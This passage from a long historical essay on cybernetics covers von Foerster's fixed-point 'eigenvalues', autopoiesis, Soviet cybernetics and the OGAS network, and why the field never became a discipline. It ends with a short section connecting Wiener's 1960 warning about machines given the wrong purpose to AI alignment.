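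The last grant came from POINT, a foundation in San Francisco, which von Foerster had asked for $16,000. It supported a course and a book, both called *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, in 1973 and 1974. He decided to retire in the summer of 1974, and the university finished closing the laboratory two years later.

Lack of money was certainly the immediate cause of the decline, and Müller concludes that it was the only cause. But the new rule applied only to military money, and civilian agencies also turned von Foerster down. He also had no successor. Maturana, a frequent visitor, recalled no meetings of the whole laboratory and said that only von Foerster could understand everybody there.

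### Pressing cosine

In 1976 von Foerster wrote a paper for the psychologist Jean Piaget's eightieth birthday that contains his clearest technical idea. He wanted to explain how a creature comes to perceive stable objects. Its movements change what it senses, and what it senses changes how it moves next. If COORD stands for one trip around this loop, then

next observation = COORD(present observation).

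After many trips, the creature may reach an observation that COORD leaves unchanged. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, and von Foerster called it an eigenvalue. He proposed that what people call an object is a token for such a stable pattern of behaviour.

A pocket calculator set to radians shows the effect. Enter any number and keep pressing the cosine key:

| Presses | Starting from 1 | Starting from 100 |
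|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5403 | 0.8623 |
| 2 | 0.8576 | 0.6507 |
| 3 | 0.6543 | 0.7957 |
| 5 | 0.7014 | 0.7650 |
| 10 | 0.7442 | 0.7355 |
| 20 | 0.7392 | 0.7390 |

Both columns approach 0.7391, the number that is its own cosine. Close to it, each press multiplies the remaining distance by about −0.67. Wiener's delayed controller behaves the same way with a *K* of 1.67, overshooting by less each time until it settles. But nobody set 0.7391 as a target, since it follows from the operation alone.

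Von Foerster's examples included "divide by two and add one", which always leads to 2 when repeated, and a formula whose results end up alternating between 0.46 and 2.45. He also asked which number words make "This sentence has … letters" true. Only "thirty-one" and "thirty-three" work. Other operations, such as adding one, never settle.

The idea plausibly explains how a baby learns to hold a ball. Whether her fingers start too wide or too narrow, she feels the ball, adjusts, and ends with the same grip, without needing a stored picture of the ball. But if someone gives her a smaller ball, the loop settles on a different grip, so part of COORD lies outside the baby. This counts against von Foerster's conclusion that objects seem to exist only in a person's own experience until she supposes that there are other people like her. He also thought that fixed points are always separate from one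 another, as objects are, but some operations have continuous ranges of them. Taking the absolute value, for example, leaves every positive number unchanged.

The mathematician Louis Kauffman, who has done much to develop the idea, admits in *On the Cybernetics of Fixed Points* that the claim that observers create the worlds they perceive looks at first like solipsism and then like a tautology. He still values von Foerster's paper as the beginning of something more. But he raises a deeper difficulty in *Eigenform*, where he finds it "enlightening and frustrating" that every recursion has a fixed point if one is abstract enough. The endless expression COORD(COORD(COORD(…))) is unchanged by one more COORD, even when COORD means adding one and the expression stands for no ordinary number. A psychologist therefore learns nothing from the mere existence of a fixed point. She would have to specify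 COORD for some real animal and predict where it settles, which von Foerster did not do.

### Networks that produce themselves

The other technical idea, autopoiesis (from the Greek for self-production), came from Chile. Humberto Maturana was a neurophysiologist whom von Foerster invited to Illinois, and the laboratory issued his *Biology of Cognition* as a report in 1970. He later developed the theory with Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components, which keep the network going and form a boundary between it and its surroundings.

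A living cell is the standard example. Its enzymes help to make the fatty molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars but does not make itself. Von Foerster described systems like the cell as open to energy but closed in their organisation. The idea gives a precise form to Jonas's point about animals and their need for food. But Maturana and Varela held that purpose belongs to an observer's description of an organism, not to the organism itself.

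In 1974 they and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model. On a grid of squares, a catalyst turns pairs of simple particles into links, and the links join into a chain that can close around the catalyst to form a membrane. The simple particles can pass through the membrane, but the catalyst and the loose links cannot. Links decay at random, and when one leaves a gap in the membrane, a loose link from inside may drift in and repair it.

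Other researchers could check this. Barry McMullin did, and in 1997 he and Varela reported that the published rules were not enough. Loose links tended to bond with one another inside the membrane, so few remained to repair it. The original program had a rule to prevent this, but the 1974 paper left it out. With the rule restored, the membrane could repair itself.

The model shows that simple rules can produce a self-repairing boundary, but not that real cells work the same way. The definition of autopoiesis also does not predict how fast a cell repairs itself or which chemicals it needs. The idea becomes much vaguer outside biology. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann treated society as an autopoietic system in which communications produce more communications, but it is hard to think of an observation that would show that a society was not autopoietic.

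### Surprises in the laboratory

The best defence of the turn to the observer is that self-reference does arise, especially in work with people. A therapist talking to a family affects the conversation she is trying to understand. After von Foerster moved to California, family therapists in Palo Alto took up his ideas, and management consultants later did the same. Pangaro, in *"Getting Started" Guide to Cybernetics*, argues that a science of observed systems cannot be separated from a science of observing systems, because people do the observing. He is an advocate, but he concedes that cybernetics had not solved the problem of machine intelligence either.

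The neuroscientist Karl Pribram put the main objection to von Foerster after a lecture. He liked the idea that people invent their reality, but asked why things happened in his laboratory that surprised him. Von Foerster replied that Pribram was so inventive that he even invented his surprises, and that he had seen something new because he had stopped worrying about explanations. The reply was charming, but if a scientist invents the results that contradict his theory as well as those that support it, no experiment can count against the theory.

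The problem of the observer did not require this. The bridge forecaster is part of the system she forecasts, but her forecast can still be wrong by 200 cars. The laboratory's most checkable work, such as the Numarete, the population curve and Conant and Ashby's theorem, treated the observer as outside the system in the usual way, as did the Chilean model of a cell. Müller finds that the laboratory published more immediately usable results in its early years than later, when von Foerster had become more interested in the theory of knowledge.

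### Cause or consequence?

The turn to the observer came too late to have caused the breakup of cybernetics. Control engineers had largely stopped using the word "cybernetics" after the 1950s, AI researchers had split off by the early 1960s, and Mead already described the movement as fragmented in the talk that von Foerster took as his starting point.

The turn to studying the observer began before the military money was lost, so that loss did not cause it. Müller dates its beginning to the mid-1960s, when von Foerster visited Maturana in Santiago and Air Force grants were still plentiful. The earlier departure of most engineers and programmers probably did more to encourage the turn, because few of the people left were likely to ask for a calculation or a working machine.

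The turn to studying the observer did narrow what remained of cybernetics. In 1987 the members of the American Society for Cybernetics decided to concentrate almost entirely on second-order work. The society had usually had fewer than 400 members. Umpleby, a former student at the Illinois laboratory and a past president of the society, says the decision reduced it to about a hundred. Second-order work attracted strong interest in Europe at the same time, mostly from social scientists and therapists.

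## What did state backing do for Soviet cybernetics?

State backing gave Soviet cybernetics money, institutes and a place in the Communist Party's programme, but it did not produce a shared theory. Scientists used the name to protect subjects that officials had suppressed under Stalin. Researchers in so many subjects adopted the name that by the 1970s "cybernetics" meant little more than work done with computers. The boldest project, a national computer network for running the planned economy, lost its political support in 1970.

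### Critics who had not read the book

In January 1950 *Time* magazine put a computer in military uniform on its cover. That May Boris Agapov, science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette*, mocked the American craze for thinking machines and described Wiener as old, fleshy and fond of cigars. Agapov took what he knew of cybernetics from *Time*. Slava Gerovitch, a historian of mathematics at MIT, explains in his Nautilus essay *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015) that Soviet journalists had a quota of anti-American propaganda to fill.

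Other writers took the article as a signal from the authorities. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii published two attacks, in which he wrote of "semanticists-cannibals" who wanted to exterminate most of humanity. He had not read *Cybernetics* either, and by then libraries had withdrawn it. Critics called cybernetics both worthless and a dangerous weapon. In 1953 an author signing himself "Materialist" asked whom it served, and in 1954 a dictionary of philosophy defined it as a "reactionary pseudoscience".

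Historians disagree about how far the Party directed the campaign against cybernetics. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, found no direct evidence that Stalin took part, and regards the campaign as routine anti-Americanism. *Cybernetics in the Soviet Union* counts only about ten hostile publications, but cites Valery Shilov's view that they amounted to a strict directive from the central ideological authorities. Krushanov, in *Towards the history of cybernetics in the USSR*, questions the usual story that Soviet philosophers persecuted the subject. Even so few publications could do a lot of harm if readers assumed the Party was behind them.

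Meanwhile the government was paying for computers. *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001) describes how Soviet scientists were under conflicting orders to "overtake and surpass" Western science and to "criticize and destroy" it. Computer engineers obeyed both by treating their machines as mere calculators. They wrote "storage" instead of "memory", and an editor retitled Shannon's main paper on information theory "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission". The machines were used for work on nuclear weapons and missiles. A cosmonaut who had used one in the mid-1950s recalled that the bomb designers had it by day and the rocket designers by night, which left perhaps five minutes for astronomers. The state therefore supported computing generously before cybernetics was respectable, but for a narrow purpose.

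### How cybernetics became respectable

In 1952 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, found Wiener's book in the secret library of a computer design bureau. He decided it was serious science and told his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov. They planned an article defending it and invited Sergei Sobolev to sign it too. Sobolev led the mathematical work for the Soviet nuclear weapons programme, which made him difficult to denounce.

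"The Main Features of Cybernetics" went to *Problems of Philosophy*, a journal that was still publishing attacks on cybernetics. The editors agreed to print it if the Party gave permission. Party officials accepted that the line on cybernetics had to change, but wanted some public lectures first. Kitov and Lyapunov gave them in 1953 and 1954. The article appeared in August 1955, more than two years after Stalin's death in March 1953.

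The three men built their version of the theory around the computer instead of the servomechanism, which linked it to a machine the state already wanted. They quoted Wiener only once, using his remark that information is neither matter nor energy and that no materialism can survive without admitting this. Critics had used the first half of that remark to accuse him of idealism. In Nautilus, Gerovitch says the three men did not try to reconcile cybernetics with official philosophy, but argued that it must be correct because it worked. Peters thinks they did try, citing that quotation and their closing call to unmask the capitalists.

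Their article appeared in the same issue as a defence of cybernetics by an unlikely ally, Ernest Kolman, a Stalinist philosopher whose victims called him the "dark angel". In a lecture the year before, Kolman had argued that the West would hardly pay for institutes and international congresses merely to discredit Pavlov. Western spending was a reason to copy the enemy, but it was weak evidence that the theory was right.

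Cybernetics quickly gained official status. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up a Council on Cybernetics under Aksel Berg, an engineer and admiral who had been the deputy defence minister responsible for radar. In October 1961 the council published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, in time for the Twenty-Second Party Congress. The Party's new programme listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism, and Khrushchev told the congress to apply it more widely in production, planning, accounting and management.

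The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) took these promises for government policy. *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), also by Gerovitch, recounts that one of the agency's analysts was briefing Robert Kennedy and other officials in October 1962 when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Days later Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, wrote that if America went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". Jerome Wiesner, by then President Kennedy's science adviser, assembled a panel of experts, but they were unimpressed. Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 and could find only one modern automated factory, a champagne bottling plant.

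### Old subjects under new names

Gerovitch's central argument is that computing let scientists reopen subjects that ideology had closed. He calls their new vocabulary of information, control and feedback "cyberspeak". Under Stalin, the biologist Trofim Lysenko had driven out genetics by calling it idealist and reactionary, and geneticists could not win an argument in those terms. But they could also describe heredity as a coded message and make their case with arithmetic, which nobody could refute on ideological grounds. For example, four chemical units taken two at a time can specify only 16 amino acids, too few for the 20 in proteins, but taken three at a time they can specify 64.

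Genetics now became "biological cybernetics". Physiologists who rejected Pavlov's scheme of conditioned reflexes practised "physiological cybernetics", structural linguists "cybernetic linguistics", and mathematical economists "economic cybernetics". Berg's council gave many of them an official home. The geneticists had good reason to want one, because Lysenko kept Khrushchev's favour until 1964.

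This was probably the most valuable thing official status did for Soviet science. It did much less for cybernetics as a theory, because these groups had only a need for protection in common. A geneticist and a linguist could both talk about codes without using each other's results. Gerovitch argues in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* that the new language eventually merged with the official jargon it had challenged, forming what he calls "CyberNewspeak".

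### A network for the planned economy

In 1959 Kitov proposed linking computers across the country into one network that would serve both the armed forces and the civilian economy. According to Peters, he seems to have been the first person anywhere to propose a nationwide computer network for civilian use. After a hearing attended mostly by generals, a commission rejected the plan on the grounds that military and civilian work must not mix. Kitov lost his Party membership and his post. In a recollection published by the Computer Museum, he said he suspected that senior officials feared losing their jobs to computers.

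Viktor Glushkov, the mathematician who headed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in 1962. His network became known as OGAS, the All-State Automated System, and was to have three tiers:

| Tier | Planned number | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| National centre in Moscow | 1 | oversee the network and serve the government |
| Regional centres in large cities | up to 200 | process data and pass it on |
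| Local centres and terminals | up to 20,000 | collect data from factories and offices |

The number of regional centres varied from draft to draft, and some had only a few dozen. Glushkov later recalled telling the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, that OGAS would cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and be harder than the space and atomic programmes combined. He expected it to return at least 100 billion.

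The state would still set output by plan, not by market prices. In *The Soviet InterNyet*, an essay published by CIRSD, Peters says that computer models were meant to predict the economy's equilibria, and that Glushkov hoped perhaps even to introduce electronic money. Kitov had called the economy "a complex cybernetic system" with an enormous number of connected control loops. Factories would report what they had made and used, computers would compare the reports with the plan, and planners would send out corrections in time to help.

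Such a loop depends on accurate measurements, as a thermostat depends on its thermometer. Suppose the plan calls for 100 tonnes of steel and a factory reports 10 per cent more than it makes. The planners will stop correcting when the reported figure reaches 100 tonnes, although the factory is then making only about 91. With a faster network, they would just reach the wrong output sooner. Soviet officials often distorted their figures to please their superiors, so OGAS would have needed a way to check the reports as well as transmit them.

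### The meeting of 1 October 1970

Glushkov presented OGAS to the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970. S4E's *Russia’s Pre-US Internet Project and the Broad History of the Russian Internet* notes that his two most powerful supporters, Kosygin and the Party leader Leonid Brezhnev, were absent. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, thought the plan too ambitious. He is said to have praised a more modest use of computers he had seen in Minsk, where they controlled lights and music in henhouses to increase egg production. The Politburo approved separate management systems for factories and ministries but postponed the network that would have linked them.

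Gerovitch and Peters both blame the ministries, but they describe the conflict differently. Gerovitch sees it mainly as a matter of power. Computerised decisions threatened officials at every level, who delayed the reform with reviews and revisions until it stopped. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) quotes his remark that the cyberneticians wanted to reform the government with a tool "whose uses the government itself defined". Peters emphasises competition between institutions. In his history of the project, Garbuzov's ministry fought the Central Statistical Administration for control of the network. Soviet ministries competed for budgets, while Washington paid American researchers to cooperate on ARPANET. Peters's introduction, excerpted by e-flux, describes the contrast this way: "The capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists". A review in Furtherfield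 objects that Peters uses the failure to portray the whole country as too corrupt and bureaucratic for progress.

There is good evidence for both accounts. In the mid-1960s economists asked the Ministry of Defence to let civilians share the network it was planning. According to Baltic Worlds, the ministry replied that it was getting all the money it asked for while the economists got none, and that if the two cooperated, neither would get any. This supports Peters's account, since officials were protecting a budget. Events after 1970 fit Gerovitch's account better. The government spent heavily on computers but left the hierarchy unchanged, and each ministry built a system incompatible with the others. Gerovitch reports in Nautilus that about 4 billion documents a year circulated in the economy in the early 1970s and about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or some 3,000 for every citizen. A factory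 manager needed more than 60 signatures to produce a flat iron.

Rivalry may not have been the only obstacle, because the country was also short of computers. Lithuania had nine in 1968. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, founded in 1963 to design the economic system, got its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school. Its first network had two machines. A united government could have bought more computers, but probably no Soviet ministry could have supplied 20,000 sites on Glushkov's schedule.

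In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile invited Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to design a much smaller network, Project Cybersyn, which linked nationalised factories to the capital by telex. Factories sent in a few daily figures, and a program related to Kalman's filter looked for changes that were more than ordinary fluctuations. Beer relied on Ashby's law of requisite variety and wanted a factory to have time to solve its own problem before the alarm went to the next level up. In an interview with CaMP Anthropology, Peters says that Beer and Glushkov both imagined their networks as a nervous system for the nation, with the state as its brain. But Beer mostly used equipment Chile already had. In October 1972 the government used the telex machines to keep supplies moving during a strike by lorry owners. Augusto Pinochet's coup ended the project in September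 1973, before anyone could tell whether it improved production.

### One name, many definitions

The leading Soviet cyberneticians could not agree on how to define their subject. Kolmogorov, who had solved the prediction problem before Wiener, based it on information. Andrei Markov based it on probabilistic networks of causes, Lyapunov on set theory, and Sergei Iablonskii on the algebra of logic. Three years after their famous article, Kitov, Lyapunov and Sobolev published another that listed four definitions of cybernetics. In 1962, a conference of about a thousand specialists settled on the "purposeful control of complex dynamic systems", which is vague enough to cover nearly anything.

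The Academy still expanded its cybernetics institutions, which began with eight sections, including mathematics, biology, linguistics and one for military work. By 1967 it had added chemistry, psychology, transport and justice, among others. Some of the original cyberneticians complained that Berg cared more about administration than research. In 1964 the information theorist Igor Poletaev warned that the subject was turning into an all-encompassing "science of sciences". The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky made the same point as a joke when he used the phrase "a complete cybernetics" to tell Lyapunov that he had put a letter in the wrong envelope.

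Peters is reluctant to call the Soviet experience a success or a failure, because nobody knows how the country would have fared without cybernetics. That caution is reasonable for the effect on society, but the competing definitions suggest that official support did not produce a shared theory. Support may even have made agreement harder. A field could gain status or protection by calling itself cybernetic, whether or not it used the theory, and a council that wanted to grow had little reason to turn it away. This makes the Soviet case a poor test of what money might have done if it had gone to a few researchers working on the same problems.

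Soviet universities created posts and courses called "cybernetics". Moscow State University founded a Faculty of Computational Mathematics and Cybernetics in 1970, but its students mainly learned applied mathematics and programming. By the 1980s "informatics" was replacing "cybernetics" as the name for such work, and Peters notes that in Russian the two words are still near synonyms for the study of computing.

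## Why did cybernetics not become a discipline?

Cybernetics failed to become a discipline mainly because it had too few problems that only a cybernetician could solve. Engineers, biologists and psychologists could learn its general ideas quickly and use them in their own departments, so they had little reason to hire a specialist. Losing grants and leaders hurt the field in some places, but it also failed to hold together in the Soviet Union, where the state funded it and gave it its own council.

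### Posts, journals and library shelves

Posts and training programmes are the easiest marks of a discipline to count. Umpleby says that American universities set up a few programmes in cybernetics, which usually closed when their founders retired or died. In 1984 a library cataloguer, Mary Powers, asked in *The rise and fall of Cybernetics* whether any university had ever had even a chair in the subject. Several had, including Moscow State University, which had a faculty with "cybernetics" in its name, and Reading in England and Trondheim in Norway, which had departments. The Trondheim department now has more than 900 master's students and about 200 graduates a year, according to NTNU's *About the Department*. But it teaches control engineering, and the Moscow faculty mainly taught applied mathematics and programming, so neither trained people in Wiener's general science.

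The American Society for Cybernetics had trouble even keeping a journal. The society grew out of a Washington lunch club whose members included employees of IBM, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, at a time when some officials feared a "cybernetics gap" with the Soviet Union. A government grant helped it start the *Journal of Cybernetics*. The society later quarrelled with the publisher and lost in arbitration, and the journal continued without it. According to Umpleby, the journal mostly published engineering papers while the field was turning to biology and the social sciences. In the late 1970s the society held no meetings, and for a few years it had a rival in Philadelphia.

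Mary Powers had noticed the decline at work. Her library used the Dewey decimal system, which gives each subject a number, and she followed the word through successive editions:

| Edition | Place of cybernetics |
|---|---|
| 1958 | A note under information and communication theories |
| 1965 | A heading under communication, with artificial intelligence and information theory beneath it |
| 1979 | Part of a main heading, "Cybernetics and Related Disciplines" |
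| Revision due in 1985 | One subdivision of systems theory, with artificial intelligence moved to computing |

Cybernetics peaked in the library classification in 1979, long after most engineers and AI researchers had stopped using the word, because librarians classify books that people have already written. Control engineering had its own number in every edition, and none linked it to cybernetics, so the classification is a better record of how the word was used than of the research.

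### A new school in Canberra

The most ambitious recent revival is the School of Cybernetics at the Australian National University (ANU), which opened in January 2021. Its founder, Genevieve Bell, came from Intel. In *Why we need a cybernetic future*, she argued that the idea of studying technology, people and ecology as one system was lost in the move from cybernetics to artificial intelligence. She wanted to train people to manage AI as it spread into machines and public life.

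The school's main degree lasts a year. Students build small computer-controlled systems, learn some Python, and study how such systems work in practice. ANU School of Cybernetics' *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025) reports that the degree passed a review in 2025 and gained accreditation for another five years. Applications for 2027 closed in August 2026, and the school's application pack, *Master of Applied Cybernetics*, limits the intake to 20. The pack describes the degree as the only master's programme in applied cybernetics in the world, which is true only if the Norwegian degrees don't count as applied cybernetics.

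The school may not last, as most of the American programmes did not. In *Inside ANU's School of Cybernetics*, the student newspaper Woroni counted 28 academic staff and 15 doctoral students and complained that the school produced little research. After the university objected, the newspaper amended the article and added that the school had suffered substantial budget cuts. The university has also removed "Cybernetics" from the name of the school's college, which is now the College of Systems and Society. Bell no longer runs the school, which had an interim director at the end of 2025.

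The ANU School of Cybernetics recently awarded its first two doctorates, according to its *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026). One thesis was about responsible AI practices in entrepreneurial organisations, and the other was about public participation in machine learning. Both are reasonable subjects, but a business school or a human–computer interaction laboratory could have supervised them. Two theses are very few to judge by, but the school has found it easier to create posts and a degree than to say which problems belong to cybernetics.

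### A science of all possible machines

The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks cybernetics was too general to have problems of its own. In notes he drafted in the 1990s, he described it as a science that "seems to have dissolved into the others". If it is the study of machines in general, he argued, it is the same as the theory of dynamical systems or of computation. If it is the study of communication and control, it covers animals, machines and societies, which do these things by quite different mechanisms and have only a few general points in common, such as the need for a channel of information.

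In 1992, Cliff Joslyn and Francis Heylighen, two advocates of the field, similarly wrote in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Cybernetics and Systems Science in Academics* that cyberneticians stubbornly pursued universal theories while researchers in newer fields worked on specific applications. They warned that a theory can become too abstract to test on a concrete problem. Umpleby adds that the founders' successors never agreed on fundamentals. He cites a thesis by Eric Dent, who found that the systems sciences had departed from classical science on eight points, including causality, self-organisation and the role of the observer. Each field stressed a different combination of these points, so the fields disagreed about which questions mattered.

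Generality cannot fully explain why cybernetics did not become a discipline, because statistics is also general, applying to crops, drugs and elections, and it has departments all over the world. One difference is that statistical methods take years to learn, so a biologist with a difficult experiment often needs a statistician. She can learn what negative feedback is in an afternoon, and if she needs to know more, she can ask a control engineer.

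The lack of a common essence does not explain why cybernetics failed to become a discipline either. In his talk *Pickering's Cybernetics* to the Cybernetics Society, Pickering (2025) said that he had once looked for the essence of the founders' writings and that this was a mistake, since even physics has no essence. But physicists share a training and a large stock of problems. Engelbert Schramm, a German researcher who surveyed the literature, thinks cybernetics did have a programmatic core. His *Genese und „Verschwinden“ der Kybernetik* (Schramm, 2005) concludes that existing models of how disciplines develop do not fit cybernetics. Its failure to become a discipline is less puzzling if the core consisted of concepts and contained few unsolved problems.

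Information theory became popular at the same time as cybernetics and among many of the same people. In *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, his Issues in Science and Technology review of Kline's history, David Auerbach argues that information theory outlasted cybernetics chiefly because it stayed a technical framework. An engineer who wants to send more data through a noisy channel can use it to calculate how close a solution comes to the best possible one.

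### A core too weak for reasoning

Another explanation is that feedback theory could not deal with learning and planning. The two-jug puzzle and Ashby's homeostat, which adapted slowly and did not retain earlier adaptations, are good evidence for this.

This explains why researchers who studied reasoning and language left, but not why those who stayed failed to form a discipline, since the anthropologists and family therapists among them had no theorems to prove. The theory could also have improved. Kalman's work was available from 1960, and researchers eventually made neural networks learn very well, though by then few of them called themselves cyberneticians.

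Mary Powers thought that many cyberneticians had not learned even their field's existing theory. They picked up control theory from one another's books, so what they knew was thirty or forty years old. She said that a car mechanic's electronics textbook now contained more control theory than Wiener or Ashby had ever imagined. A shared training programme would have prevented this.

### Money and founders

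Open University's *Conclusion*, the last page of a unit on symbolic AI and cybernetics, offers four possible reasons why cybernetics went into eclipse in the 1960s:

- Research across so many disciplines was hard to sustain.
- Its main aim was understanding, while AI promised useful systems.
- The computers of the time may have been too weak for it.
- Competition for research funding was intense.

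As evidence of the competition, the page quotes Seymour Papert, who later admitted that there was some hostility behind *Perceptrons* because he thought neural networks were wasting money and effort. The laboratory in Illinois is the best case for the funding explanation, but it lost its military grants only after control engineers and AI researchers had separated from cybernetics. The movement was already splitting up in the 1950s, when, as Stephan notes, grant proposals that mentioned cybernetics were in great favour.

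Kline puts more weight on people. In Auerbach's summary of his history, cybernetics faded because its leading figures died and the next generation had less sympathy for it. The closure of programmes when their founders retired supports this, as does the harm done by Wiener's break with McCulloch. However, leaders retire and die in every field, and their former students usually take over. A programme that depends on one person is already short of trained successors. The loss of leaders therefore better explains when particular groups collapsed than why they were so fragile.

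### Computers and publicity

People blame the digital computer for cybernetics' failure to become a discipline, but for opposite reasons. The Open University suggests that computers were too weak to run cybernetic models, while Freeman Dyson thought that digital machines had made Wiener's continuous mathematics outdated. Both may be right about different work, since a computer of the 1960s could search for a proof but could not train a large neural network. Neither explains why cybernetics did not recover its lost subjects once computers were powerful enough.

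Publicity did more obvious harm. It attracted people who liked the vocabulary but had no use for the mathematics, and by 1964 many people thought the word "cybernetics" had been overused. But information theory had the same problem. *Fortune* introduced it to the general public in December 1953 with an article that, as *TMI* recounts, began by comparing great scientific theories to great symphonies.

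Shannon responded to information theory's popularity in March 1956 with a one-page warning called "The Bandwagon", which Noll quotes in *Claude E. Shannon*. Shannon wrote that the theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He said it was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics and other social sciences, and had certainly been "sold, if not oversold". Information theory survived the hype because engineers still needed it to design communication systems. Hype can therefore discredit a field, but it probably does lasting damage only if the field has little technical work to sustain it.

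### Cursed by success?

Randall Whitaker, writing for the American Society for Cybernetics, considered whether the field had been "cursed by success". In *Proliferation of Cybernetics in the 1950's and Beyond* (2003), he argues that narrower descendants such as robotics and informatics became better known than cybernetics, and that people forgot these fields had come from it. Shalizi's example is *Spikes*, a book that uses information theory to study how nerve cells encode signals. He says it would once have been hailed as a masterwork of biological cybernetics, and is now just good neuroscience.

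In August 2021 Shalizi added that his old notes had been "a little harsh". He now thought he had been too optimistic in assuming that people already understood the need for an effective feedback channel wherever the idea was useful. So people had not fully absorbed the idea, and someone may still need to explain feedback to the managers of badly run organisations. That is a good reason to teach the idea, but it leaves little for a research department to discover.

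Other fields clearly absorbed ideas from cybernetics, but this only partly explains why it did not become a discipline. Chemists and engineers have absorbed a great deal of physics, yet physics remains a discipline because physicists kept finding new problems that other fields could not solve.

### Four countries compared

Comparing countries helps separate these explanations, because support for cybernetics differed so much between them. In Britain it depended largely on people who earned their living in other ways, such as Ashby and Stafford Beer. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist, built robot "tortoises" that steered toward light, and Gordon Pask built Musicolour, a machine that played coloured lights in response to a musician. Pickering says such projects gave the field its "sparkle", and that today's cybernetics societies have pushed them aside in favour of management and conversation.

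The table runs from the best-supported explanation to the worst:

| Explanation | What it predicts | United States | Britain | Soviet Union | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few problems of its own | Narrow groups last and broad ones break up | Fits: information theory and control lasted | Fits: striking projects, no common programme | Fits: many institutes, no agreed theory | Fits: control engineering lasted |
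| Absorption | The ideas survive under other names | Fits | Fits | Fits: much became informatics | Partly: engineers took the ideas but kept the name |
| Weak core theory | Students of reasoning and language leave | Fits | Partly: the homeostat could not scale | Partly: many groups wanted protection more than the theory | Hardly tested: ships needed control, not reasoning |
| Lost leadership | Groups fail when founders go | Fits: Illinois | Partly: few had successors | Fails: powerful leaders, no unity | Fails: the department outlived its founder |
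| Lost funding | Decline follows cuts | Partly: the split came first | Weak: there was little to cut | Fails: money did not bring unity | Little evidence: no comparable collapse |
| Hype | Overuse discredits the field | Partly: information theory survived it | Unclear: publicity also won support | Partly: the name came to cover almost anything | Fails: the name became a successful brand |
| Digital computing | Cybernetics declines as computers spread | Partly: AI researchers preferred programs | Unclear | Fails: computers helped it gain approval | Fails: engineers used computers for control |

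The first explanation, that cybernetics was too general, is easy to favour because any failed field can look too general in hindsight. But it also has the best independent support, because information theory went through the same fashion and survived, and the Norwegian department prospered by concentrating on control. Absorption by other fields ranks second because it describes what happened everywhere but does not explain why so little remained.

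The explanations in the middle of the table are closer together. I wouldn't infer much from four cases that shared books, visitors and the Cold War. A weak theory and a lack of successors also probably made each other worse. Funding and leadership matter more to the history of a particular laboratory than their places in the table suggest. For instance, another decade of grants and a capable successor might have kept the Illinois laboratory open, but its members would still have needed to agree on problems to work on together.

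Pickering would instead widen the field to include roboticists, artists, Buddhists and political theorists. He calls its "social basis" the great unsolved problem, and admits that he does not know how to solve it and that his own small attempt fizzled out. The Macy group and the Soviet council were already very broad, so adding more subjects seems unlikely to help unless the newcomers bring a problem they all need to solve.

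### Why the ideas spread anyway

The ideas of cybernetics spread for reasons that had little to do with whether they could support a discipline. Engineers already knew feedback from their war work, and Soviet geneticists and linguists wanted the vocabulary for protection. Stephan reports that Kline also connects the popularity of the word "cybernetics" with public anxiety about automation and "electronic brains".

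People in other fields could use a few ideas from cybernetics without becoming cyberneticians. This helped the idea of feedback spread and made a separate department less necessary. But researchers who never studied cybernetics did not know what others had already done. Umpleby says that key ideas therefore tend to be reinvented, and gives the example of the Santa Fe Institute, whose writers on complex systems rarely refer to cybernetics.

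## What does this history suggest for agent theory in AI alignment?

The history of cybernetics suggests that a theory of agents will last only if it solves a problem that other fields cannot and its researchers can find out if it is wrong. Like cybernetics, agent theory in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) is broad and has few tests. But its aim is more definite, and its researchers can experiment on existing AI agents.

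### A purpose and an imitation of it

Wiener described the alignment problem near the end of his life. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputed the common view that a machine can produce only what people put into it. Draughts programs that learned from earlier games could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. By then, the programmers no longer knew why the programs made many of their moves.

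Wiener warned that if a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot step in, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might achieve a victory on points that destroys the country.

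Wiener applied feedback theory to the people in charge of the machine. He argued that an off switch is not enough, because the operator also has to know when to press it. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells 6,000. If the owner sees the sales figures after 180 days, he has 720,000 unsold bottles. If he sees them after 30 days, he has 120,000, although the machine has the same wrong goal in both cases. So the owner can protect himself by choosing a better goal or by getting information sooner, and alignment researchers still work on both.

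The computer scientist Stuart Russell quoted Wiener's warning in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which made the mismatch between human and machine objectives the central problem of AI. A post on LessWrong, a forum where researchers publish much of alignment theory, pointed out the "strong overlap" between Wiener's article and the forum's discussions of risk. The post, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, quotes the war game and the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice. The overlap is real, but Wiener had no method for checking a machine's purpose and advised people to use their imagination about where the new machines might lead.

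### A small field with large questions

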